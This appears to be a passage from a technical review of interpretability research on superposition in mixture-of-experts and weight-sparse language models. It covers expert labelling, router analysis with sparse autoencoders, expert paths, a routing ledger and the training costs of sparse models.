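Gurnee and colleagues found this in dense models from the Pythia family when they searched for neurons that detect compound words. For "prime factors", they looked for a neuron that responds to the whole phrase but not to "prime" or "factors" in other phrases. Many single neurons detected their phrase almost perfectly. But on a much larger body of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One that detected "prime factors" also detected part of "International Coven".

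The reason is that a balanced test set underrepresents tokens without a given concept. Suppose the concept occurs in 1 of every 1,000 tokens. A neuron is active on 95 per cent of those tokens and, for unrelated reasons, on 1 per cent of all others. In a test with 2,500 tokens that contain the concept and 2,500 that don't, the neuron produces 2,375 correct detections and 25 false ones, for an F1 score of 0.97. In a million tokens of ordinary text, it is active 950 times on the concept and 9,990 times on something else, so the concept explains less than a tenth of its activity.

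Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron labeled as detecting the titles of scientific papers. It had an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section headings, so the neuron probably had one meaning that was broader than its label. The F1 score could not have shown whether the neuron had one broad meaning or two unrelated ones.

A poor result from a one-neuron probe is also ambiguous for the dense model. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a large model may have separate neurons for the different reasons a word is in capitals, such as abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. Each neuron could have one meaning, but a probe for "all capitals", one of the 58 concepts, would need several of them. An expert that receives mostly Python would need only the neuron for constants, so it would score higher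 than the dense model at k = 1 even if neither had any superposition.

Looking at all of a neuron's activations, weak and strong, as in MoE-X's language test, would be more informative than using a probe. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has only one meaning, because any sample may miss very rare second meanings. They also predicted that attempts to remove superposition would probably either hide it or make models less competitive.

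### Describing whole experts

Herbst and colleagues themselves do not claim that experts are free of superposition. They argue that experts are clean enough to describe one at a time, which would be much cheaper than describing every neuron. They measured how strongly an expert acts on a token x by

gₑ(x) · ‖Eₑ(x)‖

where gₑ(x) is the routing weight and ‖Eₑ(x)‖ is the length of the expert's output. This is better than the routing weight alone, because an expert that the router selects may still add almost nothing to the residual stream.

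They cut 2 million tokens of varied text into 32-token snippets and, for each expert, took the 40 on which it acted most strongly. A language model read 20 of these, along with the tokens whose scores the expert raised most, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second copy of the model then saw 10 of the remaining 20 snippets and 10 from other experts in the same layer, and judged which ones fitted the label. In the tested layers of OLMoE, ERNIE and Qwen3, these judgments had an F1 score above 0.8 for most experts.

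The labels are often narrow. One OLMoE expert in layer 15 closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and its label scored a perfect 1. Another, in layer 14, promotes terms from role-playing games, such as "raid" and "damage". Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in small tasks more than in broad subjects or particular tokens.

A high score does not guarantee that a label is right. An expert in layer 9 scored 0.88 with the label "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures". The researchers looked more closely and found that the expert detects word fragments such as "iy" and "awa" and promotes similar fragments, whatever the name refers to. It also responded to part of the website name "GuruFocus.com".

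The method also examines only the strongest 40 of about 62,500 snippets, so it could miss a second meaning that appears mainly in weaker activations. Softmax Linear Units reports the same weakness in its own evaluation. One of the failures may be an example of this. An expert in layer 11 got a label about common abbreviations, mostly because 11 of its 20 snippets contained "i.e.". The other snippets included the start of "jungle", the letters of disk drives and parts of web addresses. Herbst and colleagues blame the label-writing model for overlooking these cases. They could all be examples of completing a short fragment, or they could be several unrelated tasks.

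### Do the labels predict what an expert does?

To test 30 of the OLMoE labels, the group had a language model write 20 new prompts for each. Every prompt had a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The group then ranked all the experts in the layer by how much their output directly raised the target's score.

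In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or in the top eight, but only eight of the 64 experts run on each token, so a place in the top eight may show little more than that the router selected the expert. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the labelled expert out in 80 per cent of cases. Herbst and colleagues present this as evidence of selectivity, but an average expert is inactive 87.5 per cent of the time when checked on a single token. The better evidence is that the router selected experts much more often on the prompts written for them. The test estimates each expert's direct contribution without switching the expert off, so it does not show what the model would lose without it.

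The researchers also measured how specialised experts are. They sorted the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens, then compared the clusters each expert promotes with the average for its layer. Their score, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In late layers, experts looked much more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with 10. For the expert that closes brackets, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.35.

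They read this as a sign of narrow tasks. But splitting clusters into smaller ones never lowers this kind of score, so we should expect some increase for any expert. A high score also doesn't show whether an expert has one narrow task or several. Suppose a layer promotes 100 clusters equally. An expert that promotes only one of them scores 0.96, and one that divides its output between two unrelated clusters, such as closing brackets and words about bees, scores 0.93.

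### Mixed experts with specialised neurons

In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) take the opposite view, that single experts respond to unrelated concepts. They looked for meaning in the sequence of experts a token passes through. In gpt-oss-20b, they recorded the highest-ranked expert for each token in nine middle layers and grouped the tokens with identical sequences. One group contained "overseas" and Chinese words with the same meaning, and another contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald.

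With 32 experts in each layer, about 35 trillion sequences of experts are possible, so a sequence can identify something very specific even if every expert in it has many uses, much as in the pair code. The two studies also differ in that Herbst and colleagues described the tokens on which an expert acts most strongly, while Ye and colleagues grouped tokens by which expert ranked first, however strongly it acted.

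An expert can serve several subjects while different neurons inside it handle different subjects. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for this in six models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They measured a neuron's importance for a subject by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, which combines its activation, the length of its output weights and the routing weight of its expert. For each of nine groups of text, including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese, they selected the most important 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer.

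The neurons selected using two samples of text from the same group overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for different groups and about 6 per cent for random choices. The neurons that mattered for only one group were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also held neurons that were important for other groups. An expert can therefore look specialised or mixed, depending on whether one counts only its strongest role or all its roles.

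However, on average, only 28 to 40 per cent of the neurons selected as important for one group were exclusive to it. Some sharing is natural, because all text contains common words, and several subjects appear twice, once as free text and once as multiple-choice questions. But some of the other shared neurons could have unrelated meanings. As with Monet's specialists, even a neuron that matters for only one subject could have several meanings within that subject. Zhou and colleagues did not measure dense models in the same way, so their results do not show whether dividing neurons into experts made them more specialised.

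## Does superposition reappear in the router?

If dividing a layer into experts reduces the mixing of meanings in their neurons, that mixing may have moved to the router, which decides what each expert receives. Lasy and colleagues examined the router in two ordinary models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. They compared the hypothesis that each expert serves one coherent domain, such as medical text (the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis), with the hypothesis that each expert serves a collection of fine-grained, largely unrelated topics (the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis).

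### More topics than experts

Lasy and colleagues start by comparing the number of experts in a layer with the number of fine-grained topics. If the numbers are equal, each expert can handle one topic. If there are more experts than topics, several experts can share a topic or some can stay idle. Both hypotheses allow for these cases. But a typical layer has only 8 to 128 experts, and real text has far more topics, so some experts must handle several. The comparison doesn't show whether those topics are related, such as anatomy and diseases, or unrelated.

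The average expert in either model receives an eighth of all tokens, which makes the problem worse because few domains are likely to make up that much of general text.

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why a router might combine unrelated topics, one of which is that doing so could reduce interference. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that often occurred together tended to get orthogonal directions, while features that rarely did could overlap with little interference. In the same way, an expert that handles C++ and recipes could use the same neurons for both, because hardly any token belongs to both. An expert that handled only C++ would have to keep apart many features that are active at once. However, related topics often need similar processing, so putting them in one expert could also save neurons. Lasy and colleagues don't weigh that saving against the interference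 in this argument.

Load balancing is the other reason each expert ends up with some of every kind of text. Suppose the balancing term covers a small batch that contains only two Python files. The router would get a large penalty for sending all the Python to a few experts, so it learns to spread Python across all the experts. It learns to do the same with recipes when a batch contains only those.

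*Demons in the Detail* (2025) supports this experimentally. It compares models that balance the load within each micro-batch, the part of a batch that one processor handles, with models that balance it over the whole batch. In two of the models, a micro-batch held only one or two sequences. Experts hardly specialised by subject when the load was balanced within micro-batches. They had clearer preferences when it was balanced over the whole batch, and many had selection frequencies above 0.2 on mathematical text.

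The models that balanced over the whole batch also performed better. If mixing subjects were mainly a useful way to reduce interference, one might expect a method that encourages mixing to help. But whole-batch balancing is also a looser constraint, which could itself improve a model.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the two models that Lasy and colleagues tested. They point out that one OLMoE batch has four million tokens, less than a millionth of the model's training data, but a batch that size can include thousands of documents. The answer depends on whether the balancing term covers all of those documents or only the ones on one processor. The batch size for gpt-oss-20b is not public.

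### What load balancing does to the router

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give a mathematical account of the same pressure. They write the vector of token i as

hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

where μ is what all the tokens in a batch have in common and ξᵢ is what distinguishes this one. The router multiplies this by its matrix Wᵣ, so μ adds the same logits, Wᵣμ, to every token. With four experts, if Wᵣμ is (2, 0, 0, 0), every token is pushed towards the first expert and the load is uneven. If it is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), μ has no effect, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the ranking nor the softmax. A router that balances its load therefore has to ignore μ.

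In a batch of Python files, μ includes whatever identifies text as Python, so the router learns to ignore it. The next small batch has a different μ, and the router learns to ignore that too. Wang and colleagues suggest this is why small batches destroy specialisation, but their proof assumes small logits, and they didn't train models to test the explanation.

They did find the expected pattern in gpt-oss-20b, whose developers used a balancing loss. In its later layers, the tokens' vectors become more alike, and the router suppresses the direction they share. They found no such suppression in Trinity-Mini-Base, which balances its load without this loss. But its developers also used a different optimiser, and its vectors do not become more alike with depth, so its router has less to suppress.

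This account doesn't quite amount to the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, under which an expert has a particular list of unrelated topics. A router that ignores the subject sends each expert text on every subject, but the expert could still have one meaning that doesn't depend on the subject, such as closing a bracket.

### Counting an expert's topics

To find out what each expert responds to, Lasy and colleagues used SAEs trained on the residual stream. They first measured how close an expert is to being selected. If k experts run per token, the margin of expert i is

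mᵢ(x) = h(x)ᵢ − τᵢ(x)

where h(x)ᵢ is its logit and τᵢ(x) is the k-th highest logit among the other experts. For example, let k be 2 and the logits be 3, 2.5, 2 and 1. The first expert has a margin of 3 − 2 = 1, so it runs. The third has a margin of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so it doesn't. If a feature contributes 1.2 to the first expert's margin, removing it would lower the margin to −0.2 and the expert would no longer run.

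Lasy and colleagues estimated each feature's contribution from gradients. For each expert, they ranked the features by how much larger their average positive contribution was on tokens where the expert runs than on other tokens, and kept the top 20. They then generated a written description of each feature and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

An expert's 20 features should fall into a single cluster if the expert serves one domain, and into close to 20 clusters if the features are all unrelated. The features formed an average of 11.3 clusters per expert in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE.

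Even random features would sometimes share a cluster. If there are 50 clusters of equal size, a random feature misses a given cluster with probability 0.98, and 20 random features all miss it with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.668. The expected number of clusters that contain at least one of the 20 features is therefore

50(1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The observed values are well below this, so an expert's features are more closely related than a random selection would be. The values are also far above 1, which Lasy and colleagues take as evidence for the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis.

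### How strong is the cluster test?

The figure for chance is correct only if the clusters are equal in size. If five of the 50 clusters held half of all the features, 20 random features would fall into only about 13.4 clusters on average. The experts would then look closer to random, which would strengthen the case that their topics are unrelated. Shuffling the real features among the experts would give a better baseline.

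The prediction of one cluster is probably too strict, though. If each of the 50 clusters covered an equal share of the text, an expert that receives an eighth of all tokens would need about six clusters, even if it took only neighbouring ones. This estimate is rough because features don't divide tokens neatly, but it suggests comparing 11 with about 6 rather than with 1.

Counting clusters also ignores the distance between them. An expert with feature clusters for anatomy, diseases and surgery gets the same count as one with clusters for spices, circuit diagrams and C++. The average distance between an expert's features would distinguish these cases.

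A more serious problem is that Lasy and colleagues assign each feature to at most one expert. They do this to find what distinguishes the experts, but it can make a coherent expert look mixed. Suppose four experts all specialise in medicine and run together on medical text, and the SAE has 40 medical features. Each expert can have only 10 of them on average, so the other 10 of its 20 features must be non-medical. Experts are likely to overlap like this because these models always run several at once.

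The published cluster counts come only from the deepest layer tested in each model. In OLMoE, this is the last layer, where the SAE leaves 22 per cent of the activation variance unexplained, compared with less than 1 per cent in layer 3. The middle layers may be different. Ye and colleagues found that the router is most sensitive to surface properties, such as token identity, in the earliest and last layers.

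### Predicting which experts run

The cluster test is informative only if SAE features drive routing. To check this, Lasy and colleagues trained a classifier for each expert to predict from the features whether that expert would run. The table compares the classifiers' F1 score with those of simpler predictors. Principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most.

| Predictor | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
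|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Largest residual channels | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Largest principal components | 0.680 | 0.536 |
| SAE features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

SAE features predict routing best in both layers, and in four of the five gpt-oss-20b layers tested. The exception is layer 16, where they score 0.44 and the largest channels score 0.56. The SAE reconstructs activations least accurately in that layer, so the method depends on the quality of the SAE. The SAEs also read the residual stream before each layer's attention, while the router reads it afterwards, so the SAEs miss anything that attention adds.

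In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, the score rises from 0.28 with one active feature per token to 0.79 with 128. Lasy and colleagues regard this as consistent with mixed experts. But a domain such as medicine consists of many features, so a coherent expert would probably need many too.

They then used the features to describe each expert in words, a method they call RouterInterp. For each of an expert's top 45 features, they gave a language model passages where the feature was active, some in which the expert ran and some in which it didn't. The model combined these into one description. A second model used the description to judge 15 new passages in which the expert ran on at least one token and 85 in which it never ran.

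The descriptions had an average F1 score of 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Lists of each expert's most common tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always answering "yes" would score 0.26. So the descriptions are useful but far from complete. In gpt-oss-20b, on average, fewer than half of the passages that matched a description used the expert.

The description of one randomly chosen expert, in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, covers injuries and medical conditions, code and technical notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components. Another expert's description combines C++ preprocessor directives with spices and herbs. Many of the first expert's examples are parts of longer words, such as "bruis", "abras" and "rect" (from "rectifiers"), so the expert may partly serve to complete uncommon words. That could link some of its seemingly unrelated topics, but it would not explain the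 code punctuation on its list.

Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that experts may group inputs that need similar processing rather than inputs with similar meanings, and leave this for future work. They also consider whether the high cluster counts mean that routing fails to exploit the structure of the text, or that routing has no meaning people can understand. They reject the first explanation because mixture-of-experts models perform well, and the second because people can understand the descriptions.

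Good performance is weak evidence on the first point, because a model apparently doesn't need to divide up the text in one particular way to perform well. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) cites a companion study in which five differently structured routing arrangements led to statistically equivalent quality.

### Evidence without sparse autoencoders

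Lasy and colleagues also ran a test that needs no SAE. They took about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal texts and code. To test whether an expert received more tokens from a source than expected, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by the source's share of all tokens. The ratio is 1 if the expert receives the same fraction of the source's tokens as of all tokens. For an expert that receives an eighth of all tokens, the ratio can be at most 8, which occurs when the expert receives every token from that source.

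Some experts in gpt-oss-20b were strongly specialized for code or scientific papers, but most ratios were close to or below 1. This is evidence against experts that specialize in broad subjects, but it doesn't rule out single-meaning experts. An expert that handles lists, for example, would receive tokens from every source. Lasy and colleagues accept that the relevant domains could be defined by syntax rather than topic.

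Wang and colleagues compared pairs of tokens in five models. Tokens with similar vectors got similar router logits, but tokens with different vectors could get either similar or different logits. A linear router should behave this way, because its logits depend only on a vector's components along the router's weight directions. Unrelated tokens can therefore reach the same expert. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the router sent the word "apple" to mostly the same experts in everyday text and in code, but the overlap was smaller in later layers.

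Wang and colleagues also found that the experts a model uses are hard to interpret. In deep layers, unrelated prompts often activated almost the same experts while the model processed them, though the active experts diverged once it began generating text. They conclude that understanding expert specialisation is at least as hard as understanding the residual stream.

*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) tested whether experts divide the space of activations between them by comparing the separation between experts with the variation within each one. Across 18 layers of six models, the median ratio was 0.97, so the separation between experts was typically about the same as the variation within one. The measure uses only directions, after averages are removed, so it could miss other kinds of specialisation. The choice of expert was still not arbitrary, because the selected expert fitted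 the token slightly better than a control in all 39 comparisons when the preceding context was held fixed.

In all of these results, experts don't divide text neatly by subject. Only the SAE-based tests support the more specific claim that an expert handles several unrelated topics.

### Following a token through several layers

To explain why a sequence of experts might carry more meaning than a single one, Ye and colleagues split the residual stream h into the part that can affect routing and the part that can't:

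h_visible = Ph

h_blind = (I − P)h

P is the projection onto the directions that the router reads, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose the stream has three channels, and the router chooses between two experts by reading only the first two channels. The vector (2, 1, 5) then splits into a visible part (2, 1, 0) and a blind part (0, 0, 5). Changing the 5 cannot change which expert the router picks, but that expert still receives it. In gpt-oss-20b, the stream has 2,880 dimensions and the visible part has at most 32, one for each expert.

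Across six models, a simple classifier predicted the current layer's highest-ranked expert from the visible part with about 99 per cent accuracy. Accuracy for the next layer's expert was only about 35 per cent from the visible part, but about 65 to 75 per cent from the blind part. The router therefore uses different information in each layer, and much of what it will use next is in the current layer's blind part. The blind part also predicted the current expert about 67 per cent of the time, even though it has no influence on that choice, so successful prediction does not show that the model uses the information.

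The blind part contains most of the information about language, token identity and position, especially in the middle layers. This may explain why earlier studies found only weak links between these properties and the choice of expert.

In Ye and colleagues' experiment with gpt-oss-20b, a token's path is the list of its highest-ranked experts in layers 8 to 16:

(e₈, e₉, …, e₁₆)

where each e is a number that identifies one of 32 experts. They used about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text. Besides the groups for "overseas" and brand names, they found one for exhibitions, with words in English and Chinese, and one for nutritional substances, including "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word "grasa" (fat).

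The researchers traced 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each colon came before a type in Python code, introduced a list, or separated hours from minutes. The three uses followed visibly different bundles of paths. This shows that routing depends on context as well as on the token, but the researchers generated the text to contain these uses and compared the paths by eye.

### How much do the paths show?

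To find the source of this structure, Ye and colleagues made similar groups from the visible part of the stream, the blind part and the whole stream. For each of the three, they divided the tokens into 32 clusters per layer and then grouped tokens with the same cluster assignments in all nine layers. They sampled 100 groups from each, and an automated judge removed those it couldn't interpret.

At least 95 per cent of the groups passed in all three versions, but the groups differed mainly in variety. Ten tokens sampled from a group included on average 4.3 different ones in the visible version, 1.4 in the whole stream and 1.1 in the blind version. Groups in the blind version were easy to interpret because they mostly repeated one token. The visible version grouped different words with a shared use, which supports the claim that the router responds to something more abstract than the word itself.

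However, the 95 per cent figure describes groups of clusters, not groups of actual expert paths. Ye and colleagues also didn't screen single experts the same way, so the study doesn't measure how much clearer a path is than one expert. Some improvement is almost inevitable, because each additional layer splits the tokens into smaller groups, and tokens that match in nine layers are likely to have similar vectors.

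A group of tokens can also be coherent even if its meaning is spread over many groups. Words for "overseas" might follow hundreds of paths, each containing nothing else. Path-based descriptions would then be accurate but very numerous. Testing for this would require starting from a meaning and counting the paths its tokens take.

### Is a path a form of superposition?

In one sense, paths meet Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition, which requires that features overlap and that a decoder can recover them. The nine layers have 9 × 32 = 288 experts, so one can write a path as a list of 288 numbers, nine of which are 1 and the rest 0. If more than 288 meanings each have their own path, the lists can't all be orthogonal, and some meanings must share experts. The complete path still identifies the meaning, so a decoder can recover it.

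In the pair code, two features could be on together, which caused false readings of others. Paths avoid this because a token has only one highest-ranked expert in each layer, so two paths never add up within one token. However, this also limits a path to one label per token, while the residual stream can represent many features at once. Using all four active experts would give 35,960 possible sets per layer, but each token would still have only one of them.

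The answer also depends on what each expert contributes to the path. If one layer's expert stands for "noun" and the next layer's for "abroad", the path is an ordinary combination of two features, and neither expert has unrelated meanings. If each expert groups tokens arbitrarily, the meaning exists only in the combination, as in the pair code. Ye and colleagues argue that each layer groups tokens along a different axis, which is closer to the first case, but they don't identify the axes. The cluster counts from Lasy and colleagues fit the second case better, but they have the weaknesses described above.

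Neither study shows that superposition has moved, because neither compares mixtures of many small experts with mixtures of a few large ones at the same loss. It would also help to test the path result by grouping a dense model's tokens by their most active neuron in each of nine layers. If those groups were as coherent as the ones formed by expert paths, the router would not be the source of the coherence.

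### A router with its own memory

An ordinary router reads the same residual stream as everything else, which makes it hard to separate routing information from the rest. Javat and Kazakov gave the router a memory of its own, a list of 128 numbers called the state. The routers read it, but the experts don't. With x as the token's vector and s as the state, the logits in layer ℓ are

z = Wₓx + Wₛs

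After each layer, a learned component proposes a change u, and the state becomes

s_new = clip(s + u, −5, 5)

where "clip" keeps every entry between −5 and 5. Because the state is the sum of all the changes actually made, one can calculate exactly how much each earlier layer contributed, through the state, to the router's preference for one expert over another.

For example, suppose the state has two numbers, and the weights for expert a minus those for expert b are (1, −2). If three layers change the state by (0.5, 0), (0, 0.3) and (1, −0.5), they contribute 0.5, −0.6 and 2.0 to the preference for a. The total is 1.9, the same as the preference calculated from the final state, (1.5, −0.2). Javat and Kazakov call this list of contributions the routing ledger.

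They converted two small dense models, SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-270M, into mixtures of experts. Each layer has 16 routed experts, two of which run, plus one expert that always runs. They trained each version three times on about 30 billion tokens. The state added less than 1 per cent to the computation. Perplexity rose by 0.19 per cent for SmolLM2 and fell by 0.06 per cent for Gemma, though the Gemma change was too small to distinguish from zero. Gemma's results on other benchmarks were too noisy to rule out a loss of more than one percentage point.

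The trained routers relied heavily on the state. Setting its contribution to zero changed which two experts ran in 87.6 per cent of decisions in the SmolLM2 model and 69.9 per cent in the Gemma model. Some of this effect could come from a constant part of the state that acts like a bias. Replacing the state with its average instead would show how much depends on the particular token.

Using the full state instead of only the latest change also improved prediction of the top expert four or eight layers later, by 19.4 percentage points for SmolLM2 and 12.2 for Gemma. More than 90 per cent of the absolute contributions in the ledger came from changes before the most recent one.

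The ordinary residual stream also contains this information. At the largest training budget, a learned 128-number summary of it predicted later experts with 83 to 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 and 77 per cent for the state. The ledger covers only what passes through the state, and a large contribution doesn't always mean a large effect. In a more detailed analysis of one training run, a gradient-based ranking predicted the effect of removing a change better than the ledger did.

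Javat and Kazakov do not claim that any entry in the state has a meaning. Superposition could have moved to the state, since it is a new place where features could share dimensions. The state is easier to examine than the residual stream because it is small and separate from the experts. Natural next steps would be to fit an SAE to it and to test whether a narrower state mixes more features in each entry.

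### Mixed experts with clean neurons

An expert can serve several topics with separate neurons for each, so the evidence for mixed routing can be consistent with the one-neuron probes and expert labels of Herbst and colleagues, which suggested relatively little polysemanticity inside experts. Suppose one expert receives both preprocessor directives and spices, and has one neuron that responds to "#include" and another that responds to "cumin". The router's direction for this expert must respond to both topics, so the routing is polysemantic. Each neuron is still monosemantic, and a one-neuron probe for either concept would score well.

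The experts have enough neurons for this. An OLMoE expert has 1,024, or about 95 for each of the 10.8 clusters in the cluster test. A gpt-oss-20b expert has 2,880, or about 255 per cluster. Lasy and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss the toy mixture-of-experts experiment, which measured overlap inside the experts' weight matrices. That overlap can be low even if the routing decision is mixed.

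The two groups also looked at different tokens. Herbst and colleagues labelled experts from the passages on which they acted most strongly, while Lasy and colleagues tested descriptions on a broader range of passages in which the expert was used. Both studied layer 15 of OLMoE, where one expert is labelled as closing LaTeX brackets. If that expert receives close to an eighth of all tokens, most of those tokens can't be LaTeX brackets. On the rest, it must either do something else or add very little to the residual stream.

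Lasy and colleagues applied the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues to OLMoE. It scored 0.31 in their own test, compared with more than 0.8 for most experts in the original. For 19 per cent of experts, the descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero. The original test was easier because it accepted looser matches and used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67. Still, the zeros suggest that some labels describe an expert's strongest role and miss most of the others.

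Unrelated topics in the same expert may use separate neurons or share them. According to the interference argument, they share an expert so that they can share its neurons. If they do share neurons, the neuron for "#include" might also respond to "cumin", and the expert would be computing in superposition. A one-neuron probe for code could miss this if its counterexamples included few recipes. Herbst and colleagues also allow for superposition between experts.

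One could distinguish these arrangements by choosing an expert that handles two unrelated topics, switching off the neurons that matter most for one topic, and measuring the loss on both. The loss should rise on both topics if they share neurons, but only on the targeted topic if they use separate ones. Zhou and colleagues found fairly little overlap between the neurons that matter for different subjects, which favours separate neurons. However, they compared subjects across whole layers, not unrelated topics within a single expert.

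### Models designed for single meanings

These results come from ordinary mixtures of experts, except Javat and Kazakov's, which come from a design that doesn't aim to give experts meanings. Lasy and colleagues discuss Monet and MoE-X but did not run the cluster test on either, and it is unclear whether anyone else has.

The counting argument applies differently to the two designs. Monet has twice as many experts per layer as the SAEs for gpt-oss-20b have features, so its experts need not each cover several topics. But its experts share parts, so a cluster test should cover the rows and columns as well as the experts.

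Each MoE-X expert receives a quarter of all tokens on average, and the router doesn't select experts by topic, so the experts are probably mixed. This would not contradict the design's aim, which is to make neurons interpretable.

Making experts extremely small does not settle the question either. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* describes experts of rank one, each of which can write to the residual stream along only one direction. It calls them monosemantic by construction, yet classifies only 15 per cent as monosemantic specialists, in categories such as time, geography and finance. A single output direction limits what an expert can add, but the router could still select that expert for unrelated kinds of text.

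## Does superposition return as the models grow?

A weight-sparse model can grow by becoming wider, by keeping more nonzero weights or by training on more text. Gao and colleagues found that these changes affect its circuits differently.

| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuits | Average connections per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| More width, same number of nonzero weights | Lower | Smaller | Fewer |
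| More nonzero weights, same width | Lower | Larger | More |
| More training text | Lower | Generally larger | Unchanged |

Only extra width improved both the loss and the circuits. OpenAI's optimistic summary is that bigger and sparser models can be more capable and have simpler circuits. But Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in 2026.

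### Width and the choice of connections

A sparse matrix stores information in the positions of its nonzero weights as well as in their values. If a model has L0 nonzero weights and N positions where it could put them, specifying the positions takes about

L0 · log₂(eN/L0)

bits, where e is about 2.718. For 10 million nonzero weights among 1 billion positions, this is 10 million × log₂(272), or about 81 million bits. With 10 billion positions, it is about 114 million bits. The values of the weights would take 160 million bits at 16 bits each, so the positions hold a substantial part of the information in either model.

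Gao and colleagues use a rougher version of this count to explain why a wider model can do more with the same number of nonzero weights. That accounts for the lower loss but not for the smaller circuits, because a model could use the extra information to pack in more features.

The number of channels and connections matters more for superposition. With ten times as many weight positions, each matrix is about 3.2 times larger in each dimension. The residual stream has room for 3.2 times as many orthogonal features, and the average neuron has 3.2 times fewer connections. Both changes should favour giving each feature its own neuron, since superposition usually saves neurons by using extra weights.

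The smaller circuits could also have less interesting causes. Gao and colleagues count edges, and the same number of nodes will tend to have fewer edges between them in a wider model. Pruning also has more sets of nodes to choose from, since a model with ten times as many nodes has about 10³⁰ times as many possible sets of 30. Drori's nonsense task could show how much this larger choice matters. If the circuit for that task also shrank as models got wider, some of the improvement would come from pruning having more sets to choose from.

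Models with sparse activations provide separate evidence about width. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models with different MLP widths and numbers of active neurons. For some of them, a language model described 100 random neurons, then used each description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Guessing would be right half the time. In models with no limit on active neurons, accuracy was 57 per cent when the MLP was as wide as the residual stream, 61 per cent at four times that width and 67 per cent at 32 times. Accuracy was 87 per cent at 32 times the width with only eight neurons active. Width therefore seems to help a little by itself, but much more when combined with a limit on active neurons.

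They also estimated how much width it takes to offset a stricter limit:

loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3 per cent, and making the MLP 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. This result is encouraging, but it applies to small models trained on children's stories and has not been established for weight sparsity.

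Extra neurons also help only if training makes them useful. With eight active neurons, the share of dead neurons rose from 3.5 per cent at 32 times the width of the stream to 22.9 per cent at 64 times.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a small dense MLP to imitate a layer with eight times as many neurons. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 neurons from the original layer. If each original neuron had been represented in just one dense neuron, the average would have been eight, so each must have been spread over about 19 dense neurons on average. A shortage of neurons can evidently bring superposition back even when a layer starts with fairly clear features.

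### Why sparse weights are expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for this work, are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers, which makes it hard to save work by skipping multiplications by zero.

A GPU copies a block of neighbouring weights into fast memory, where units called tensor cores process the whole block at once. A block of 128 by 256 weights has 32,768 entries. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, about 33 nonzero weights are scattered across the block. The GPU can either process all 32,768 entries or fetch the 33 individually without using the tensor cores.

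The tensor cores on Nvidia's H100 perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues found that the slower units became worthwhile only when fewer than 1 per cent of weights were nonzero. They also tried a regular pattern in which at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. Some GPUs can skip zeros in this pattern, but the speedup is at most a factor of two and was usually smaller in practice.

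Training has other inefficiencies that a fast method for multiplying sparse matrices would not remove. To calculate the gradient for a weight matrix, the GPU multiplies two dense matrices. Only the gradients of weights that are nonzero after the update matter, but the training procedure has to calculate the update before it can tell which weights those are. The optimiser also keeps running averages for the zeroed weights. Finding the largest weights and activations takes significant time. The models also start dense, so much of the training happens before they become very sparse.

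Gao and colleagues think that better software and optimisation could considerably reduce the extra compute that weight-sparse models need. The code released with *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* already trains models about three times as fast as Gao and colleagues' code in its author's tests. But Gao and colleagues don't expect scattered weights ever to be as efficient as dense ones, even on specialised chips. Connecting arbitrary weights to the circuits that multiply them takes extra wiring, which leaves less room for arithmetic.

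Training takes so much compute that it is hard to test whether models as wide as large SAEs would lose their remaining superposition. Going from 2,048 channels to about 2 million, and widening the MLPs in proportion, would give each matrix about a million times as many entries. Training a model that large is infeasible unless training can skip the zeros.

### What could explain the size limit?

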